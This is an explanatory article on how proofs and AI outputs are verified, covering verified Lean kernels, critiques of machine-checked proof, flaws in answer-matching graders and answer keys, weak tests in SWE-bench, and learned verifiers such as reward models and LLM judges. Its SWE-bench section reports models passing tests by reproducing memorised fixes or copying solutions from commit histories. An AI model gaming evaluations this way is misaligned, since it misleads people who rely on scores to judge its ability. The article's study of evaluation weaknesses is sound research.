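Breitner thinks that more checkers were useful but that the real fix was a verified checker, meaning one with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche, which helped check the Riemann proof, is such a checker. Paulson mentions another, Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

Proving a checker sound forces someone to justify every rule, and a bug appears as a step that can't be justified. *Keel* (2026) gives an example from outside mathematics. Linux can run small programs inside its core if each comes with a proof that it is safe, and an existing checker for these proofs was unverified. While building a verified replacement, the researchers found 13 bugs in the old checker. It skipped some proof steps altogether, including 7.2% of all steps in its own test collection. The researchers found one faulty rule when they tried and failed to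 prove it sound. They then forged a certificate that the old checker accepted and the new one rejected.

De Moura believes the same process would have caught the Collatz bug if it had been finished for the kind of definition involved. Lean4lean was partly verified in July, but its proof had not yet reached such definitions.

A proof about a checker still has assumptions. Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory it uses to interpret Lean is consistent, and anyone who runs the program also assumes that the compiler translated it correctly. The first assumption goes somewhat beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which underlie nearly all of mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that set theory can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of this type theory can be translated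 back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that type theory would therefore give a contradiction in the extended set theory. To guard against compiler errors, people can run con-leche alongside its Rust translation or a kernel written in another language.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read a proof, criticise it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton revived the argument in November 2026 in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's release of 722 papers. Their three objections to machine-checked proof concern specification, regress and utility.

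DeMillo and Lipton begin their case about specification with Euler's formula, which says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 4. Euler had assumed a solid without holes or cavities in the 1750s, before anyone had the concepts to say so. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to find the right definition. DeMillo and Lipton argue that formal definitions need the same long scrutiny, and that an AI can produce a flawless proof of the wrong thing.

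DeMillo and Lipton are right that definitions need scrutiny, as the textbook translations show. But Euler's formula is an odd example to use against proof checkers. Under a definition of "solid" that included picture frames, the formula would be false and a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof. The author would have to find the missing assumption and write it down. The kernel can't judge whether a definition is good. For instance, it can't detect that one is so narrow that the theorem is boring. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems the definitions will never settle and provers will always report failure. But Lean's kernel had already accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by the date of their preprint, 18 November 2026, and it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis two days later.

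The regress objection is that a checker is itself software and needs checking. DeMillo and Lipton say that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The model's reasoning doesn't belong on this list, since the kernel would reject a bad proof from any source, and the translation matters only for the statement. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as a sign that the process is fragile. Buzzard reports that the three papers retracted by mid-November, because of a sign error, had no Lean code, which if anything counts in favour of formal checking.

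The rest of the list is a serious concern. DeMillo and Lipton cite a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who showed that a compiler can insert a hidden flaw into the programs it compiles while their source code looks clean. Reading the kernel's code is therefore not enough. DeMillo and Lipton are also right to object to the claim, which they quote from Lean's home page, that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", because the summer's bugs disproved it.

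However, a long chain of trust can still be strong. Different people can run kernels written in different languages, with different compilers, on different machines, and a hidden flaw would have to make all of them accept the same false theorem. DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure in July to "shared architectural blind spots", which would undermine this argument, but by de Moura's account the two faults were unrelated. Lean4lean's inherited bug would have supported their case better.

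They also worry about a "Single Point of Collapse". Because a contradiction implies every statement, one false theorem in a shared library could let people prove anything. This is a real danger, but the stored proofs make recovery possible. Once someone finds a kernel bug, a corrected kernel can recheck the whole library, and de Moura says con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds. He concedes that external checkers can't yet handle the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. A wrong definition does less damage than a kernel bug. It can make later theorems mean something other than what readers expect, but it doesn't make the library contradictory.

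### Is accepting Lean an appeal to authority?

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes's method of accepting nothing until he is fully convinced himself. By this standard, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. He sees Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic who challenges every step of a proof, and finds it an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic.

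Most people who hear that Lean accepted a theorem have neither run the checker nor read the statement, so they are relying on other people's word. So is a mathematician who cites a published theorem without working through the proof, which is common and often unavoidable. By Friedman's standard, much of what any mathematician uses would count as belief on authority.

An outsider can test a report that Lean accepted a proof more easily than a referee's judgement. Testing the report requires the file, a suitable computer and a checker from someone the reader trusts, whereas testing the judgement requires understanding the proof, which may take years of training. The blog post *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) makes this point against a popular post that mocked the Riemann proof and claimed that nobody could check 250,000 pages. Lean exists so that people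 can confirm a result without understanding its proof, but they still have to trust the formal system and the program that implements it.

Testing the checker still doesn't give Friedman the experience he wants, which is seeing why something must be true. One of his examples is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one. Running a program gives good grounds for believing the fact, but it doesn't provide that experience.

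### Correctness without understanding

DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is that an unreadable proof would be useless even if the statement, the kernel and the proof were all perfect, because it would carry only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They think a proof is valuable because other people can use its ideas on different problems. If a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it, they consider its utility "effectively zero".

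But knowing only that the checker accepted a proof can still be very useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X". A proof of the hypothesis would establish every such X, whether or not anyone understood the proof. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through the literature removing the "if", and that the conditional theorems were valid anyway. They were valid, but they would imply nothing about X if the hypothesis were false. In software, knowing that the proof was accepted is often all that people need. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, its system for deciding who may access what, and a customer mainly needs to know that the system has the required properties.

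A better version of the objection is that mathematicians don't chiefly want correctness. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that an informal proof's value isn't explained by the possibility of formalising it. On this view, a formal error matters because it is a sign that the reasoning differs from successful mathematical reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues would like to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and grant that a bare answer can be useful, but they say that much of the interest in the problem comes from the hope that a proof would bring techniques for other questions.

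These are reasons to want more than a checked proof, but they don't make the theorem less likely to be true. An explanation isn't evidence of correctness by itself. People have found false proofs illuminating, and DeMillo and Lipton themselves say that refuting a proof can lead to new mathematics.

*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how it was found. Tao asks how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously welcome it. The patient needs the treatment to work, but a researcher developing the next treatment also wants to know why it works.

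Tao worries that publishing machine solutions before anyone has digested them discourages people from looking for more insightful ones. DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that such solutions bring mathematical progress to a halt, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem about fifty years after the first proofs. Mathematicians gave it some of their highest honours, even though nobody had doubted the result.

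## How much does a matching answer or a passed test show?

Few AI outputs come with a formal proof. The usual fixed check for a mathematics or science question compares the model's final answer with an answer key, and the usual check for code runs the program against a set of tests. Both checks can reject correct work and accept incorrect work.

### How a program compares two answers

An answer-matching program first extracts the final answer from the response, for instance by looking for a box or the words "the answer is". It then normalises the answer by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression.

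*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer that failed. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them and a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball weighs P, and the problem is to find the tension in the rope. The reference answer is √6P/18, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). These are equal, because multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer.

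A text comparison would reject the model's answer because the symbols differ. A numerical comparison needs a value for P, and with P = 1 both expressions come to about 0.1361. A computer algebra program could subtract one expression from the other and simplify the result to zero. The benchmark's grader, which scores an answer by how much editing it would need to match the reference, gave this one a score of zero.

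Algebraic comparison is the most flexible of the three, but it can't always succeed. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can always decide whether two expressions are equal when they are built from functions such as sine, the exponential and the absolute value. Practical checkers stop without an answer if they reach a time limit.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and asked for numbers to avoid comparing formulas. One question originally asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version specifies the axion's speed, the strength of its interaction and several other quantities, and asks for the rate at two masses. Correct formulas then give the same two numbers however they are written. But the question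 has to fix every convention that affects those numbers. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions didn't, so their answer key allows for the different conventions that the models used.

### An audit of four answer checkers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often answer checkers reject correct answers, without anyone having to judge the answers. Xin started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of which were generated for the audit, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing 12/36 instead of 1/3. The rewritten answers are correct by construction, so every rejection is a proven error. Other rewrites change the meaning, for example by changing a number by one, so every acceptance is an error. With 43 kinds of rewrite and four checkers, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

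Two of the checkers are settings of one library, Math-Verify. The default setting looks for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third checker tidies up the answer and compares it as text. The fourth, a cascade, compares answers first as text, then as numbers with a small tolerance, then algebraically.

Counting only the forms that each checker claims to handle, the text checker accepted 95.2% of the correct rewrites, the cascade 87.3%, default Math-Verify 79.9% and plain Math-Verify 53.8%. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the correct rewrites. The rejection rates depend heavily on the type of answer:

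| Correct rewrite | Default Math-Verify | Plain Math-Verify | Text checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added space, line break or punctuation | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Square root typed differently | 0.2% | 31.4%* | 35.1% |
| Set or interval typed differently | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |
| Fraction not in lowest terms | 0.0% | 100%* | 100%* |

*The checker doesn't claim to handle this form, so these cases don't count towards its overall rate.

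With its default settings, Math-Verify accepted every fraction that wasn't in lowest terms, which takes some mathematics, but rejected ½ when a full stop followed it. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its errors, and those errors should be easy to fix.

The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of correct answers. It also accepts off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. That tolerance makes sense for a rounded measurement but not for a count. The cascade accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers overall, but this average does not show the sharp threshold at 10,000.

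These percentages are not false rejection rates for real model outputs, because models don't use all these forms equally often. Xin cites a rate of nearly 38% that Cai and colleagues measured on real outputs. The ranking also depends on the mix of answers. Without the 2,000 generated answers, the text checker's acceptance rate falls to 87.8%, slightly below the cascade's 88.3%. But the differences are large enough that a benchmark score means little unless its authors name the checker and its configuration, which they rarely do.

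### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues initially thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had failed several of their 50 problems that it had in fact solved. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Once corrected, each of these solutions agreed with Astra's, and Astra's final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

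Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reference answers on a test are wrong. A model that answers 700 questions correctly has about 314 answers rejected, of which about 14 are correct. A model that answers 990 correctly has about 30 rejected, of which about 20 are correct. For the stronger model, a rejection is more likely to come from an error in the key than from a mistake by the model.

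Real keys can be much worse than this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard.

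Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, including part of Humanity's Last Exam. They traced 308 errors and found that 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer, 95 from a grader rejecting a correct answer, and only 19 from the model. After the physicists repaired or removed faulty questions and regraded the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark CritPt rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, although the second figure covers only 54 of the original 70 questions.

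For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had marked all of the model's attempts wrong, so they could find correct answers it had rejected but not wrong answers it had accepted. The new scores also rely on a language model to compare answers with the corrected keys. The true scores could therefore be somewhat lower, though such errors seem unlikely to account for most of the increase.

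A model's answer and the answer key can also contain the same mistake. Some of the physicists who contributed to TheoPhysEval used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a wrong reference answer might match a wrong answer from a similar model, and nobody would have a reason to recheck the problem.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, ¼. The same method also turns 12/24 into ¼, which is wrong. An answer checker would accept the first result because it doesn't check the method.

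A matching answer is good evidence for the reasoning only if bad reasoning would be unlikely to produce it. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, but it will almost never match a six-digit number. This is why Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for answers that were difficult to guess. Even when an answer is hard to guess, though, the model could have memorised it or made two mistakes that cancel.

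Yeadon and colleagues asked three frontier models to solve 79 physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false step in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. The labels don't record how much each false step mattered to the argument, so some may have been minor slips.

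These figures are uncertain. When the physicists and the language models reviewed the same solution, they agreed on whether it contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24. The questions also required exact answers, which are harder to guess, so the share of correct answers with bad reasoning could be higher on multiple-choice tests.

This matters more in mathematics, where the argument is often the point. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) ranks models by the quality of their proofs, using measures such as brevity and simplicity. When the ranking includes every solution with a correct final answer, Gemini 3 Flash's position benefits from solutions that reach the right answer without justifying it. An engineer who only needs the tension in a rope may not care about the derivation, but one who plans to reuse the method on a different structure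 should.

### What a set of tests can establish

A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. A thousand tests cover almost none of them, and a program that stored the thousand expected results would pass every test. But a function that takes one 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. If the expected results are right, passing all of those tests proves that the function is correct.

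If a program passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 0.1%. That may be good enough for a photo filter, but it doesn't rule out a failure that occurs once in a million runs, or one that an attacker can trigger deliberately.

Software developers usually write tests for the change they have just made rather than choosing them at random. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark from 2023, is based on such tests. Each problem comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model receives the issue and the old code and submits a patch, a set of code changes. The patch has to pass the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, as well as older tests that check that everything else still works. SWE-bench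 Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers reviewed for fairness.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two reasons why an incorrect patch can pass its tests. Sometimes the tests never run part of the code that the fix affects, and sometimes they run it but check too little of what it does. To expose the second weakness, the researchers generate plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then write new tests that reject them.

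In work that Xin cites, Rajan found that 28.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have tests that accept an incorrect patch. This is not the share of accepted patches that are wrong, since a model trying to fix the problem may never submit a patch that exploits the gap in the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines AI-generated patches that passed all the developers' tests. Of the patches that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made extra changes to the program's behaviour. Tests written for a particular fix can easily miss such changes, because the developers had no reason to expect them.

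Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, apply a stricter standard than the tests. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected AI patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were badly written, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were incorrect. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would.

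### What became of SWE-bench Verified

The same tests also reject correct patches. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of about 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark.

One problem requires a change to pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the problem description, so a patch that does the same job with a different function name fails. Another problem describes one bug in the algebra library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

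A model could still pass some of these tests if it had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the problem description. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had added this parameter. OpenAI then tested three models, each from a different company, for memorization, and all three could reproduce details of fixes or problem descriptions. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

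OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro to be broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The faults included tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code.

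A copied fix still fixes the bug, so it was correct for it to pass the tests. The pass was misleading only as a measure of the model's ability. Gaps in the tests are the main concern when people use test results to decide whether to install a patch, but memorised and copied solutions also matter when they use the results to compare models.

### Comparison with an existing program

Tests are much more informative when a program that already behaves correctly can supply the expected results. Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can use the original game this way. Companies usually sell games as machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, and keep the readable source code private. In matching decompilation, people write new source code, compile it with the same compiler as the original, and compare the resulting machine code with the game's. They revise each function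 until every byte matches.

A byte-for-byte match is far stronger evidence of correctness than a passed test. If two functions have identical instructions and use the same data and surrounding code, they do the same thing on every possible input. A failed comparison shows which instructions differ. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of AI's recent success with old software to being able to check new code against the original.

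*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes the three months that developer Maurice Heumann spent using AI agents to rebuild a popular first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009) and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original exactly. The administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, says this kind of work used to take several volunteers years for a moderately sized game. On 15 October 2026, the administrator announced that the site would close because AI had broken the community side of the hobby (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

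The other 17% of the functions may still be correct. Two functions can give the same results on every input and still compile to different instructions, so an exact comparison rejects many correct versions. For these functions, developers can run the old and new code on the same inputs and compare the results. This again tests only a sample of inputs, but the original game can supply the expected result for as many as they have time to try.

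A match also shows only that the new code does what the old code did, including its bugs, and not that anyone can read it. A file that contained the original instructions as raw assembly language (a direct transcription of machine code) would match perfectly without recovering any of the readable source. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that AI users had turned the site's progress percentages into a "hollow numbers game". Koebler also describes rushed ports (versions of a game adapted to run on other machines) that barely work. A port for a different processor needs different machine code, so its developers can't use an exact match to check the finished program.

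## How do learned verifiers judge, and where are they needed?

Many tasks have no answer key, tests or original program to compare with. No fixed procedure can decide whether an essay is persuasive, whether a summary leaves out the main point, or whether a proof written in ordinary English has a gap. Learned verifiers are mostly a substitute for people, who can judge these things but are far too slow for training, where a single run can produce millions of responses.

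### Which tasks are easy to verify?

The AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei mentions a competition problem, an essay and a diet as examples, and the list sorts them like this:

| Property | Competition problem with an answer key | Essay | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Only in part | Mostly |
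| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, checking the facts can take longer than writing | No, a trial takes years |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Not by human readers | No, each diet needs its own participants |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly, though bad reasoning can give the right answer | No, readers disagree | No, many other things affect health |
| Solutions can be ranked | No, they are right or wrong | Yes, by ratings | Yes, by health outcomes |

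A learned verifier can help much more with the essay than with the diet. An essay's quality depends largely on readers' opinions, so a model that predicts those opinions in a second provides most of what is needed to judge it. The diet has to be judged by its effect on people's health over many years. A model can predict that effect, but somebody still has to run the trial to find out whether the prediction is right.

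People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance. Wei points out that a competition problem is trivial to check only because somebody has already worked out the answer, and that good test cases make code easier to check.

### The verifier's law

Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify".

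Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so this record can't show that AI solved the others because they were easy to verify. A better test would train the same model on the same problems and change only the checker. Researchers at Meta have done this, and their results, described below, support the first part of the law.

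The second part is harder to test because it has no deadline, although Wei predicts that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". "Possible to solve" is also ambiguous. A 2048-bit RSA number has factors that are easy to check, but finding them is far beyond current capabilities. If "possible to solve" only means that a solution exists, the law implies that AI will factor the number, and easy checking is no reason to believe that. If it means that feasible methods can find a solution, the law is little more than the claim that AI will do whatever can be done.

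Factoring lacks the fifth property, since dividing by a wrong factor doesn't show how close the guess was. So a model whose attempts all fail gets no training signal, even from a perfect checker. The law therefore seems good at predicting which kinds of task AI will improve at fastest, but poor at predicting whether it will solve a particular hard problem.

### Reward models and step scorers

A reward model takes a question q and a response r and outputs a single number, R(q, r). Its training data usually consists of pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. For a preferred response $r_w$ and a rejected response $r_l$, the standard training loss is

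$$-\log \sigma\big(R(q,r_w)-R(q,r_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first response. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

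The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. If both responses are wrong, the reward model will still rank one above the other. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *VerifyBench* that score scales vary greatly between reward models, so most benchmarks only count how often a model scores the better response higher. Anyone who wants a reward model to accept or reject answers has to pick a threshold using labelled responses.

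An outcome scorer learns from solutions labelled right or wrong and estimates the probability that a whole solution is right. A step scorer, usually called a process reward model, rates each step. People can label the steps by hand, but this is slow. A common shortcut is to have a language model continue the solution several times from each step and count how many attempts reach the reference answer. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step three and only 1 of 8 after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. These labels can be wrong, because a continuation may repair an error, and a correct step may leave a problem still too hard for the model to finish.

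If a step scorer gives the three steps of a solution 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, one common rule takes the lowest score, 0.2, as the score for the whole solution. The low score also shows that the third step is the place to look for a mistake.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge with no extra training. The prompt contains the question, the response, sometimes a reference answer, and an instruction to reason about the response before giving a verdict. In Yan and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama 4 Scout judged 90.0% of responses correctly with a reference answer and 74.0% without one. With the reference, the model mainly had to compare two answers instead of also having to work out the right one.

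A rubric divides one large judgement into several smaller ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A second model answers the questions for each response, and the reward is the fraction answered "yes". For example, if an instruction asks for a four-line poem that mentions the sea and contains no question marks, a response that meets two of these three requirements earns 2/3.

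Averaging verdicts across a checklist makes the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). For ten items, the standard deviation is then at most 0.16, compared with up to 0.5 for a single yes-or-no verdict. In practice the errors are partly correlated, so the benefit is smaller. Partial credit also has a drawback: a response that breaks one of ten requirements still earns 0.9. Training on checklist rewards nevertheless raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following. IFEval uses fixed rules for grading, so the measured gain doesn't depend on a learned judge.

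*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how well three inexpensive language models, used as rubric judges, agreed with human labels on about 5,000 judgements. On yes-or-no questions about students' chemistry answers, the models agreed with the teaching assistants 76% to 79% of the time. On language learners' essays, they gave exactly the same level as the human raters only 14% to 30% of the time, whereas the raters matched one another 51% of the time. On a set of ratings of AI assistants' replies, all three did worse than a program that always gave the same rating, which was right 60% of the time.

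Some of this gap may come from unwritten conventions. The language models read the researchers' version of each rubric instead of the raters' original instructions, and they gave lower ratings than people did on most of the collections with graded levels. Judges that are consistently too strict can still rank responses well, but a rubric that seems precise doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it as people do.

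### Where learned verifiers beat fixed rules

Learned verifiers can be useful even when a reference answer exists, because a correct answer can be written in many ways. Meta's *Reasoning over mathematical objects* introduces Principia, a set of problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Math-Verify, a rule-based library, rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni, because the two differed in letter order and in how the i was typeset.

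*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares Math-Verify with OpenAI's o3 model on a sample of 200 answers where the two disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half only by o3. Two people labelled each answer, and they gave the same verdict on 168. Of these, o3 was right on 158 and Math-Verify on 10. These figures show which checker to believe when the two disagree, but they are not general accuracy rates, because the sample leaves out every answer on which the checkers agreed. Smaller models that had played no part in choosing the cases also did well. Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, agreed with the human labels on 92% of the 168 answers.

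The researchers then trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, six times, using two problem sets and three checkers. DeepScaleR is an older set whose answers are mostly numbers. The table gives each trained model's average score across several benchmarks. The untrained model scored 13.3.

| Checker used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (fixed rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
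| general-verifier (small model trained to compare answers) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large general model) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker hardly mattered when the answers were mostly numbers, but it determined whether training worked at all when they were complex expressions. The small trained verifier left the model worse than before, even though it had agreed with the human labels on 83% of the disputed answers. This is early evidence that a verifier's accuracy on a test set poorly predicts how it will perform in training.

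These results have two weaknesses. o3 graded the Principia part of the benchmark average, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote the training problems and their reference answers and also awarded the rewards. However, the model trained on Principia with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B also improved from 12.5% to 22.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 10.2% to 24.0% on the 2025 AIME. Those exams have whole-number answers written by people, so a biased grader is unlikely to explain the gains.

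Two unrelated benchmarks called VerifyBench measure how well verifiers compare responses with reference answers. Yan and colleagues' version has 2,000 responses, half of them correct, each labeled by at least two people. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the responses correctly, and GPT-4o-mini 92.9%. Math-Verify judged 83.6% of numeric answers correctly but only 8.6% of answers in words, which it was not designed to read.

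A harder set contains 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. GPT-4o scored highest, at 72.6%, but a checker that rejected every response would have scored 70.9%, because 709 of them are wrong. Another judge's verdict therefore adds very little when strong models disagree about an answer.

The other benchmark, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), also called *VerifyBench*, has 3,989 questions at university or competition level in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained to compare answers were the most accurate, and the best reached 96.5% in chemistry and 89.1% overall. They tended to reject correct answers in unusual forms. General models accepted more of these, but also more wrong answers. Verifiers in this comparison could output at most eight tokens (short pieces of text), so general models could not reason before judging, which probably accounts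 for some of the difference.

### Judging proofs in ordinary language

A written proof has no final answer to compare, so the verifier has to follow the argument. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six language models as verifiers on proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected) ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while guessing would give 50%.

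Smaller models lost most of their accuracy by accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the mistaken step and accepted it as correct. At other times it filled a gap with its own argument, then judged the proof as if it had included that argument. One effective instruction made use of this gap-filling by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial.

Prompt wording affected every model's performance. A strict step-by-step prompt made models reject many correct proofs and lowered the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues got better results by running a model with 12 prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%.

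Partial marks are harder to assign. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions worth between 0 and 7 points. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large differences most. The agreement between two human experts was 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, and none got above 0.53 without either. The experts designed the errors to lose a chosen number of points, so these errors may be subtler than the mistakes that models usually make.

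Ospanov and colleagues also had four scorers, a mix of reward models and step scorers, choose the best of 16 gradings by the same language model. They repeated this with four language models. In only two of the 16 combinations of scorer and language model did the scorer agree better with the experts than a simple majority vote did. The scorers had not been trained to assess gradings, so the result mainly shows that a scorer trained for one job may not transfer to another.

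These error rates are too high for some purposes. *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, which ranks models by proof quality, avoids proof-only problems because it found the strongest judges too expensive to use at scale and the cheaper ones either too inaccurate or biased in favour of certain models.

### What a verifier can learn from examples

All of these accuracy figures are averages over a test set. The learning theory of Balcan and colleagues shows what such an average can guarantee. Their basic result, that fairly few labelled examples are enough to pick an accurate verifier from a finite class H containing a perfect one, has a short proof. A candidate with an error rate above ε gets m random examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With |H| candidates, the chance that any bad one does so is at most

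$$|H|\,(1-\epsilon)^m$$

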